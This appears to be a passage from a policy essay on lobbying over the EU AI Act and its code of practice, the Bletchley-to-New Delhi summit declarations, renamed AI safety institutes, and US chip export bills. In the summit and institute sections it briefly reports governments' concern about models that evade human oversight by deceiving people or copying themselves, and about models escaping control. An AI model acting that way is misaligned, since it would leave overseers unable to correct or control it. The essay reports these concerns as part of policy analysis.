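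A year later, Andreessen Horowitz used the same argument against SB 1047, that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than models. The argument had a particular weakness in Europe, where many businesses build products on American models. If the law covered only applications, those businesses would be responsible for flaws in a model they had not trained and could not inspect.

National companies help explain the governments' position. In *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, Meyer (2023) points to Germany's enthusiasm for Aleph Alpha, a developer backed by SAP and Bosch, and to the French start-up Mistral. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder who was President Macron's digital minister until 2022, led the start-up's lobbying. As minister he had said that Europe needed "more regulation". In 2023 he helped organise a letter in which 150 European companies warned that the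 Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty.

Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, counted 12 meetings between Aleph Alpha and German ministers or state secretaries from June to November 2023. In its lobbying papers, the company asked the government to regulate applications rather than models, and the government adopted this position. The group also found that 78 per cent of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests. These figures measure only access, and a government that wanted a domestic AI industry would have listened to Mistral and Aleph Alpha anyway. Mistral's access was still remarkable for a company with 22 employees.

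The sovereignty argument looked weaker in February 2024, when Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which would invest €15 million and host Mistral's models on its servers. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been lobbying on Microsoft's behalf. Such a small investment is poor evidence of that, but lighter duties on models would have helped Microsoft and OpenAI regardless of Mistral's motives.

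Negotiators reached a deal in December after a 36-hour session. They kept binding duties but dropped most of Parliament's proposals, including checks on fundamental rights. They reserved the heavier duties for models above the computing threshold. Corporate Europe Observatory thought only GPT-4 exceeded the threshold at the time, and called the outcome a major victory for Big Tech. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, found the final Act "perfectly manageable". Huang also reported in The Information that lawmakers loosened the rules after the three governments resisted.

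The governments had wanted a code of conduct instead of legal duties, but they got legal duties and a code of practice to explain them, so "victory" seems too strong a word. Companies failed to avoid regulation, but they gained another chance to influence what it would mean in practice.

### Drafting the code of practice

The code is voluntary. Developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act, but those that don't must show compliance by other means. Independent experts chosen by the Commission led the drafting from September 2024, in four working groups with nearly 1,000 participants.

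Each side thought the other had too much influence. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that "other stakeholders" heavily outweighed model developers, and they did outnumber them. But Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, reports that developers had their own workshops with the chairs. The other 350 or so organisations submitted questions in advance through an app and could respond during meetings only with emojis. Civil society got its own workshop after the third draft, when the organisers said only minor changes were still possible.

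Developers know how their tests work, and the code would be of little use if none of them signed, so it made sense to consult them separately. That does not explain why, according to the investigation's sources, the other participants never received the promised minutes.

The two campaign groups also complained to the European Ombudsman about the consultants who supported the drafting, as Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (2025). The lead firm, Wavestone, had a contract with Microsoft to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted, said such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a political problem.

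### What changed between the drafts

The most disputed changes came between the second draft, of December 2024, and the third, of March 2025. The German parliament's lobby register contains one of the papers that companies sent in between, which Google Germany sent to the finance ministry on 17 February 2025 (Lobbyregister, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle*, 2025). The two-page *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* objected that the second draft would expose trade secrets and revived ideas that lawmakers had already rejected. It also said that compulsory third-party risk assessments contradicted the Act.

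On copyright, Google recommended that companies' checks on their training data "should be subject to 'reasonable efforts'". Under the third draft, developers would make "reasonable efforts" to learn about datasets they acquired from others and to limit output that infringed copyright. The earlier draft had prohibited such output outright. The new wording closely matches Google's, but the phrase is common in legal writing and other companies made similar complaints, so Google's recommendation may not have been what persuaded the drafters.

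Civil society's other main loss was over discrimination. The second draft had separated systemic risks, which developers would have to address, from additional risks, which they could consider. Google and Microsoft asked in identical words for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to be moved to the optional list, and the third draft moved it there. Seven MEPs who had negotiated the Act protested that checks on risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

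The Act gives some support to each side. Its definition of systemic risk expressly includes harm to fundamental rights, as the MEPs said. But the risk must be specific to the abilities of the most capable models, and discrimination against job applicants may not meet that test because much weaker models can do it too. The change suited people worried about catastrophe better than critics of present harms, because loss of human control stayed on the compulsory list.

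EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, notes that the Commission was by now also trying to cut red tape, partly in response to a 2024 report on competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister. In April 2025 the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission opposing the code and urging a pause in implementing the Act, according to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025). Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access in the last weeks of drafting.

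The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. Companies did not get everything they wanted, since the code still expects developers of models with systemic risk to use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. Authors and artists were also disappointed. In *Erste Einschätzung des finalen Code of Practice vom 10.7.2025* (2025), urheber.info complained that developers could describe their training data in terms as general as "web crawling".

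### Who signed, and who asked for a delay

Signatories of the code were promised less paperwork and more legal certainty. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Google signed, though Google warned that the Act and the code might slow the development and use of AI in Europe (Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*). xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

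Meta refused to sign any of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act, in a statement reproduced in datenrecht.ch's *Take-Aways (AI)*. Some of the commitments were more detailed than the Act, but a code that only repeated it would have given companies no guidance. Meta still has to obey the Act, and the Commission had said it would watch non-signatories more closely. Meta has also kept trying to change the code, and its entry in the German lobby register lists revising it as a lobbying aim (Lobbyregister, *Änderungen am EU Regulierungsrahmen für KI*, 2026).

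Copyright seems to have been a bigger obstacle than safety for at least one company, xAI, which signed the chapter on catastrophic risks but not the one on copyright. A participant from an AI governance non-profit had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright.

European companies asked for more time. BeBeez reported that in early July 2025 the founders of Mistral and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs joined Mercedes-Benz, Siemens Energy and others in a letter seeking a pause, days after a similar letter from start-ups including Synthesia and Lovable. Their best argument was that companies were weeks away from legal duties and had only just seen the code that would explain them. The Commission did not delay those duties, which began on 2 August.

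### The Digital Omnibus

Companies had more success with the rest of the Act. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the rules on high-risk systems were due to apply. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the new dates for those rules.

| Rules | Original start | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
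| High-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit, policing and insurance | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
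| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine those models' developers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The official reason for the postponement was that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. The late standards were a real problem for companies such as hospital suppliers, which cannot easily design products to meet standards that are not yet available. But lawmakers chose fixed dates instead of making the rules apply only once the standards were ready, so companies could face the same problem again in 2027.

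Industry had wanted a broader delay. In Lobbyregister's *Facebook Germany GmbH* (2026), Meta's German subsidiary says it sought a pause in implementing the whole Act and supported simplifying it through an omnibus. It sent Germany's digital ministry papers on changing the Act in May 2025 and in February and March 2026. The subsidiary spent about €1.45 million on lobbying in Germany across all subjects in 2025.

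The American government had also asked for a pause, and in February 2025 President Trump had threatened tariffs on countries that taxed or fined American technology companies. It is hard to judge how much this contributed to the Omnibus, because European manufacturers and start-ups wanted a delay for their own reasons. The American government did not get everything it asked for, since the Omnibus kept the duties that matter most to OpenAI, Google and Meta. The relief went largely to companies that sell or use AI for particular purposes, many of them European.

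Nearly the reverse happened in the United States, where the preemption bills of 2026 targeted state laws on frontier models and mostly spared rules on the use of AI. Europe largely spared its duties on models, probably in part because they already applied and most leading developers had agreed to the code. People worried about discrimination in hiring or policing lost more, first in the code and then in the Omnibus.

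### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents from developers, evaluate their models, restrict access to the market and impose fines (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026)). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), and may have to examine models from some of the world's richest companies.

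The office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One set went to developers of advanced models, whom the Commission did not name, and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office. Arab 48 reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients.

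Accounts differ on the date and legal force of the requests. Mondaq dates them to 29 August and calls such requests legally binding. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August and says the documents were titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler is probably more reliable on the date, because his firm represents developers in dealings with the office. If a reply is inadequate, the office can evaluate the model.

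In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the EU had sufficient tools to deal with AI systems that escape control. No fine or restriction on a general-purpose model had become public by early December. Four months is a short time for a regulator to build a case, so the lack of public penalties is weak evidence of how strict the Commission will be. To impose its first large fine on an American developer, the Commission would also have to be willing to risk Trump's tariffs.

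### Lobbying instead of election spending

In the United States, companies and investors threaten to use super PACs against legislators, and the industry planned to spend about $100 million on the 2026 elections. In the EU, European companies and their American rivals have concentrated on lobbying officials and trying to change draft rules. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of corporate power, estimates that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million in 2025 lobbying on EU technology rules, a total that covers much more than AI.

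The AI Act leaves much of its detail to codes, guidelines and technical standards, so changing a few words in these after the vote can help a company more than having a friendly legislator. Companies also have less to gain from spending on elections, because most MEPs run on party lists, often under national spending limits, and nobody elects the Commission's officials.

The camps did not follow party lines either. In 2023 a Christian Democrat and a Social Democrat defended Parliament's text against France's centrist government, Germany's Social Democrat-led government and Italy's right-wing government. Robert Habeck, Germany's Green economy minister, called for "innovation-friendly regulation", while Green MEPs wanted an inquiry into Mistral's lobbying. Chueri and Törnberg's finding that parties become more positive about AI when they are in government fits this pattern well. A minister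 promoting a national AI company has a reason to resist the rules, and an MEP from the same party may not share it.

The opponents' most effective argument has been that the rules make Europe less competitive. Europe has few frontier developers, and the fixed costs of compliance burden small developers most. However, the rules for systemic risk initially applied only to the largest American model, so relaxing them would have helped OpenAI more than Mistral. The competitiveness argument is stronger against the documentation and copyright duties, which also apply to smaller European developers.

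Both sides can appeal to sovereignty. Mistral and Aleph Alpha argued that Europe needed its own models and should not burden the companies making them. Someone equally worried about dependence on the United States could conclude that Europe should enforce the Act precisely because the US government objects to it. The American dispute over preemption was also about who has the right to make the rules. But the states were resisting their own federal government, while the Commission faces a foreign one that can impose tariffs.

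## The international summits and the move away from "safety"

While the European Union was writing its law, a wider group of governments began meeting to discuss the same models. Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, followed by South Korea in Seoul in May 2024, France in Paris in February 2025 and India in New Delhi in February 2026. None of the summits produced a treaty, and every promise governments and companies made there was voluntary. The texts still show what governments would agree to put in writing about severe risk. Governments warned of catastrophe in the Bletchley text, but the New Delhi text did not use the word "risk".

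### The four declarations

At Bletchley, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They were most worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology, and models that developers might fail to control. They agreed to study these risks together and to write their own policies, which left each government free to do very little. Ten of the countries and the EU, without China, also met ten AI companies and endorsed the UK government's statement *Safety Testing* (2023), on cooperation between governments and developers on testing.

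The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul. The next day, 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement, which the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces. This statement is more specific about severe risk than any other summit text. The ministers described models that could help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They planned to work out thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

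Sixteen companies made a parallel promise in Seoul to set risk thresholds for their own models and, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below those thresholds. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the pledge. It was the most demanding commitment of the summit series, but nobody could enforce it.

The Paris statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) contains no thresholds. It uses the word "safety" four times, twice in a sentence praising the earlier summits, and the only risks it mentions are those "to information integrity". The signatories gave far more space to digital divides, jobs and energy use. They also launched a platform for AI in the public interest.

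The New Delhi declaration, as India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published it, does not contain the words "safety" or "risk" and uses "voluntary" ten times.

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU; ministers: 27 and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund |
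| US, UK and China | All three | US and UK | China | All three |
| Uses of "safety" | 12 | 8 in the leaders' declaration | 4 | 0 |
| Severe risk | Catastrophic harm, deliberate or unintentional | Weapons, and models that evade oversight | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Company promises | Cooperation on testing | Thresholds, and a halt above them | None in the statement | Data on AI and jobs; testing in more languages |

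Word counts are a crude measure, because the governments in New Delhi did call for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI, and someone worried about bioweapons could argue that "secure" covers them. But the declaration never identifies a danger that AI should be secure against, and leaves the response to "industry-led voluntary measures" and unspecified policy frameworks.

The companies' promises changed in a similar way. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture India's AI Trajectory from Consensus to Capability* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories of the New Delhi commitments. The signatories agreed to publish anonymised data on how people use AI at work and to improve testing across languages. These commitments did not cancel the Seoul pledge, but they were much less demanding.

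The language probably weakened partly because there were more signatories, and 90 governments will find less to agree on than ten would. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the United States, China and 26 other countries agreed on the word "catastrophic" in 2023.

### The turn at Paris

Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety, "the title of the conference a couple of years ago", but about "AI opportunity". According to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off" and that restrictions would unfairly benefit incumbents. He also said the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. Later in the speech, he said the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing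 about safety", according to The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*.

Vance's examples of harmful regulation included the EU's Digital Services Act and its data-protection law, which deal with online content and privacy. Someone could oppose both laws and still want developers to test whether a model can help build a weapon. Vance treated safety, censorship and European bureaucracy as one problem, which made his case easier to support but did not answer the concerns ministers had set out in Seoul.

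American business groups and free-market think tanks liked the speech. Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, called it a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised its rejection of precautionary regulation.

But Vance can't have caused the change in the Paris statement. Diplomats usually negotiate such statements for weeks beforehand, according to Worldcrunch, and the United States refused to sign this one. The governments that did sign had dropped severe risk from the text without American agreement. France had its own reasons for wanting a different kind of summit. It used the event to attract investment in its AI sector and announced commitments of more than €109 billion, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. It had begun planning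 the summit well before Trump's election, and had opposed binding EU duties on models in 2023.

The United Kingdom also refused to sign, for what CSIS calls very different reasons. The American delegation would not endorse "sustainable and inclusive" AI. The British government told reporters that it agreed with much of the text but wanted more "practical clarity" on global governance and more on the "harder questions" of national security (BBC, *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*).

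Downing Street denied that it was following Washington's lead. Its stated reason is at least consistent with the text, which has almost nothing on national security. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. The trade body UKAI was pleased that refusing would keep opportunities to work closely with American partners.

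The American and British governments both endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, which is better evidence of their motives in Paris than what they said at the time. The American position was consistent, since the declaration contains neither "inclusive" nor "sustainable". Britain's endorsement was inconsistent with its earlier position, because the declaration has one general paragraph on security and relies on voluntary schemes for everything else. The British government may have decided that signing a vague text did no harm, but its endorsement still makes the national-security explanation for Paris harder to believe.

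People worried about severe risk thought the Paris summit had wasted an opportunity. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *AI Action Summit*, reported that discussions of AI's risks had been pushed to the side. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, warned that governments which do not prepare together may later find themselves "scrambling to act under intense time pressure". The summit let the deadline for severe-risk thresholds pass without any mention of them, and a voluntary process has little besides deadlines to keep it moving. It did not remove any protections, because the Bletchley and Seoul summits had not bound anyone either.

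### The G7

The G7, a group of seven large democratic economies, made a similar change that year. Kraus found that the word "safety" does not appear in its 2025 Statement on AI for Prosperity. The leaders worried mainly about the strain on power grids and about some people or countries missing out on the technology. Two years earlier, the G7's code of conduct for developers had covered biological threats and "self-replicating" models.

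A statement about prosperity naturally focuses on benefits, so the missing word is weaker evidence than it seems. Kraus puts more weight on the pattern across several forums. He attributes it largely to the Trump administration, but also to industry lobbying, competition with China and growing evidence that AI is useful and profitable. These causes are hard to separate. The French case suggests that economic ambition would have weakened the safety agenda even under a different American president, though probably by less.

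Cooperation between specialists survived better than agreement between leaders. Kraus mentions joint testing by several national institutes, a British–Canadian agreement and the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by Bengio. Ministers may have found it easier to fund research on severe risks than to talk about them in public.

### The renamed institutes

In 2023, Britain and the United States had each set up a public body to test frontier models. Shortly after the Paris summit, the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. A few months later, its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

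In Britain, the renamed institute's work mostly became narrower. The institute said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", although in 2023 it had promised to study bias and misinformation. It continued to work on severe risks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covered models' abilities in biology and hacking, the strength of their safeguards and whether they might escape control. Ministers had listed the same dangers in Seoul. People concerned about AI's present harms therefore lost more from the change than those worried about catastrophe, as they also did with the EU's code of practice.

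According to Kraus, the American body's mandate now also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". It still evaluates models, so it has to both test American companies' products and defend those companies abroad. Its September 2025 evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models found them less capable and less secure than American ones. That may well be true, but a foreign government would have found it easier to accept from a body with no duty to promote the American industry.

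Neither the British nor the American body ever had the power to block a model's release. Britain remained concerned about dangerous models after adopting the term "security", but the change in Washington went beyond the name.

### Britain's missing bill

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The party won, but the government published no such bill. According to Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate*, the government refused to sign the Paris statement and later announced that it was delaying the bill indefinitely. The government's September 2026 update on AI policy did not list a bill.

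Many commentators attributed the delay to Britain's wish to avoid American tariffs and stay on good terms with Trump. The Queen Mary article questions whether this convenient explanation is enough, and looks for domestic causes in British governments' view of AI as a source of growth. Kraus notes that ministers repeatedly postponed legislation but published an AI Opportunities Action Plan.

The best argument for waiting is that Britain has little leverage. LabourList's *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast*, an opinion article of April 2026, argues that policies limiting AI development could make Britain's voice "irrelevant" in Washington and San Francisco, though it does not discuss the bill. Britain depends on American technology investment, and most of the companies the bill would cover are American. If they refused to share their models with the AI Security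 Institute, the government might know less about the risks than it does now.

This argument would be good against a ban or a strict licensing system. It is much weaker against a bill that turned existing promises into duties, because the main developers had already pledged in Seoul to set thresholds and respect them. Most of them also accepted the EU's code of practice and stayed in Europe. Britain has less leverage than the EU because its market is smaller, but a modest bill would not have required much of developers.

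Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took the opposite view from the government. On 14 September 2026 it called for a wide-ranging AI bill to deal with severe risks to human rights, and for a single regulator. The case for a single regulator is that people harmed by an AI system may otherwise have to work out which of several authorities is responsible. The committee's bill would be far broader than the one in the manifesto, which could make it harder to pass. A short bill for a handful of developers has few likely opponents outside those companies, while a general AI law also affects banks, hospitals, employers and the police. The EU ran into this problem when it had to postpone its rules on high-risk uses.

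### The objection about global inequality

Lower-income countries have a reason to be suspicious of safety rules that richer countries write, because the rules might protect the lead that a few companies already have. Those companies trained their models before most of the rules existed. The fixed costs of compliance weigh most on small developers everywhere, and would be especially hard for a company in Nairobi or Dhaka to bear. Limits on open-weight models could also remove the cheapest way for a poor country to adapt AI to its own languages and needs.

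The summits gave this suspicion some support. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and India all signed the Bletchley declaration and the Seoul ministerial statement, but none was among the ten countries that endorsed the testing statement and the leaders' declaration. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that many people hoped the Indian summit would help middle powers and keep the benefits of AI from going mainly to a few American and Chinese companies. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) describes the resulting approach to governance as built around jobs, languages and fair access, with safety no longer a central theme.

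Vance made a similar argument, that restrictions help incumbents. It was an odd argument for him to make, since he promised in the same speech to keep the United States in the lead.

The reply is that the effect depends on whom the rules cover. The thresholds in most frontier laws place the main duties on companies in rich countries and China, and a start-up in Nairobi would have none. Poorer countries also have more to lose from an AI-assisted epidemic or cyberattack, because their hospitals and computer networks are less able to cope. Safeguards tested mainly in English may also fail for people who speak Hindi or Swahili, so the New Delhi commitment on multilingual testing helped both safety and inclusion.

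This reply works well for safety plans, tests and incident reports. It is less convincing for limits on open-weight models or chip sales, which restrict what a poorer country can obtain, whatever their effect on safety. Fair controls of this kind would have to offer poorer countries something in return, such as guaranteed access to computing power.

The New Delhi summit did not secure that either. Its declaration addresses lower-income countries' priorities, but the signatories only "take note" of a charter on spreading access to AI, which they describe as voluntary and non-binding. The declaration does not require any government or company to give those countries chips.

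## Security claims about AI: acceptance and backlash

In American politics in 2025 and 2026, presenting frontier AI as a security threat was only partly effective in winning controls on it, although Britain's testing for severe risks had survived the change of name from "safety" to "security". Members of both parties accepted security arguments for keeping advanced chips away from China, but they were slower to accept them for rules that bind American developers. The Defense Department also used a security argument against a developer that had set limits of its own.

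### The parts of a securitising claim

In the theory that Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in 1998, a speaker makes a securitising claim by telling an audience that a threat endangers the survival of something they value and asking them to accept an exceptional measure to protect it. If the audience refuses, the attempt to securitise the issue has failed. A claim can be securitising whether or not the threat is real, so the term does not imply that the claim is false.

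In a well-known example from 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement, published by the Center for AI Safety, that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories were the speakers, and their expertise was the reason to listen. The threat was extinction, and what needed protection was humanity. The audience was presumably governments and the public, although the sentence mentions neither. The comparison with nuclear war suggests a drastic response, but the statement names no exceptional measure, and a signatory might have wanted anything from a research budget to a worldwide ban.

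That vagueness probably helped the organisers collect signatures, but it makes the audience's response hard to judge. The governments that signed the Bletchley declaration later that year accepted something like the earlier signatories' description of the threat, but agreed only to ordinary measures against it.

### Threat language and risk language

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) looks for security claims about AI in 25 American texts from government bodies, technical experts and the press. It labels passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", then counts the codes and checks which ones appear together. It interprets the results using a three-way distinction from research on climate policy.

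| | Threat language | Risk language | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the speaker describes | A direct danger to survival, often from an adversary | Conditions that could lead to harm later | A problem that policymakers can manage |
| What the speaker wants | Defence against the danger | Precaution and better governance | A balance with other goals |
| What it can justify | Secrecy and exceptional powers | Safety margins and monitoring | Compromise |

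Official texts differed sharply in emphasis. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "regulation" made up 20.3 per cent of the codings and "militarization" 1.6 per cent. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body, the figures were 3.3 and 10.7 per cent, and the report mentioned China 696 times. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the institutions' mandates, since a national security commission is meant to consider adversaries. They also considered whether the difference was partisan, because most of the threat-based documents came from Trump's first term. But at least one of Trump's orders put less emphasis on threats, and the researchers had too few texts to tell.

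The texts also differed over who was in danger. Most of the scientists warned of a danger to humanity, whereas Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who now runs an investment firm, wrote in 2024 of a threat to the United States and the "free world" from China. Both kinds of claim sometimes support the same rule. A rule that makes developers guard their models against Chinese spies, for example, also keeps those models from terrorists, which benefits other countries. But a government that fears its rival more than the technology may build faster and test less. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence.

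Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer risk language to threat language, because threat language encourages secrecy and rivalry, and they would eventually like AI to be handled through ordinary policymaking. Their study can't show that risk language wins more support, because it measured what speakers said and not how audiences reacted. They also selected government documents that explicitly discussed AI and security, so their counts don't show how common such language is, and one long report can outweigh several short statements.

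President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results. Drug and aircraft companies face similar duties without a declared emergency, and California, New York and Illinois later passed AI disclosure laws through ordinary legislation. A power to halt models is harder to present as routine, so its supporters depend more on persuading people that the danger is severe.

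### The race with China

People who describe AI development as a race with China disagree about what to do. Those who oppose controls argue that advanced AI will decide which country dominates and that China is close behind, so any rule that slows American developers gives China the lead without making the world safer. David Sacks made this argument in August 2026 against a proposed body that would test models before release. "China's gonna win if we do this," he said, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an article hostile to Anthropic.

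The argument about competition with China is strong against a rule that would delay American models for months while Chinese developers carried on, but much weaker against the disclosure duties in the state laws. It also assumes that the main danger is coming second. If developers cannot control what they build, an American company that won by skipping its tests would have the same problem as a Chinese one. Supporters can answer that an American winner would be more careful, but that company would need a large enough lead to have time to be careful.

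Some people who want safety rules also want chip controls, partly because frontier models need large numbers of advanced chips. If China has fewer of them, the American lead should grow, which should make caution easier. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote of the need to "defeat our autocratic adversaries" and noted that Anthropic had argued for strong chip controls and had given up several hundred million dollars by refusing to serve firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Sacks took nearly the opposite position. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia scores lobbying win as US Congress rejects chip export bill*, he repeatedly suggested selling China more American chips to strengthen American technological leadership.

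### The chip bills of 2026

In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 model to approved Chinese customers. The next month Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, was promoting the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress a say over such sales. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) reports that the conservative activist Laura Loomer called the bill "pro-China sabotage disguised as oversight". Mast replied that critics were repeating Nvidia's talking points for selling chips to China.

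Mast's committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. By early December 2026, congressional negotiators had agreed to attach it and two other measures to the annual defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* describes the versions they accepted.

| Bill | What it would do | What industry says against it |
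|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Block sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, a generation above the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; limit Chinese firms' remote use of chips in overseas data centres | It would push China to develop its own chips faster |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Tracking is untested and may not be feasible |
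| MATCH Act | Restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, first by negotiating with allies and then by applying American controls abroad | It would add cost and uncertainty for suppliers |

None of the three had become law by 4 December. The defence package, which has passed every year for half a century, still had to pass.

The bills have sponsors from both parties. The Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren lead the Senate effort for AI OVERWATCH, and The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) names the Republican Bill Huizenga and the Democrat Bill Foster as the representatives behind the Chip Security Act in the House. Companies have mostly followed their commercial interests. In 2025 Nvidia and the White House defeated the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority in buying advanced chips. Microsoft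 and Amazon, which buy those chips, supported it. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*, citing Politico, reports that Nvidia and its competitor AMD asked the administration in September 2026 to press Congress to drop the new restrictions.

Nvidia's main argument is that shutting it out of China gives Huawei, its Chinese competitor, a protected market in which to improve. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman, offers a precedent. In 1998 he voted to treat commercial satellites as munitions, and foreign manufacturers responded by designing satellites without American parts. He also points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

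Huawei is clearly growing, but American law may not be the cause. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Something besides the licence rules was therefore keeping them out. The satellite comparison also depends on whether Chinese companies can match the product, which is why the MATCH Act covers the machines that make chips. The objection to tracking became harder to believe when Nvidia announced it would require some foreign cloud companies to use software that can locate its processors.

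In November, between the defeat of GAIN AI and the agreement on the new bills, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed. American officials were investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore customer of Nvidia, over the diversion of chips to China. US intelligence officials had reportedly concluded that the former executive was a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang said he never believed this, and Beijing called the allegations unfounded. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* describes Republican leaders who had stayed quiet a year earlier and now sounded "like converts".

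The scandal probably affected the timing more than it changed opinions. Mast's committee had voted in January, and senators had put AI OVERWATCH into their version of the defence bill in July. Democrats had just won both chambers, so Republican leaders had a reason to settle the terms while they still could. A spying allegation about one company's chief executive also gives legislators no new information about what AI models can do.

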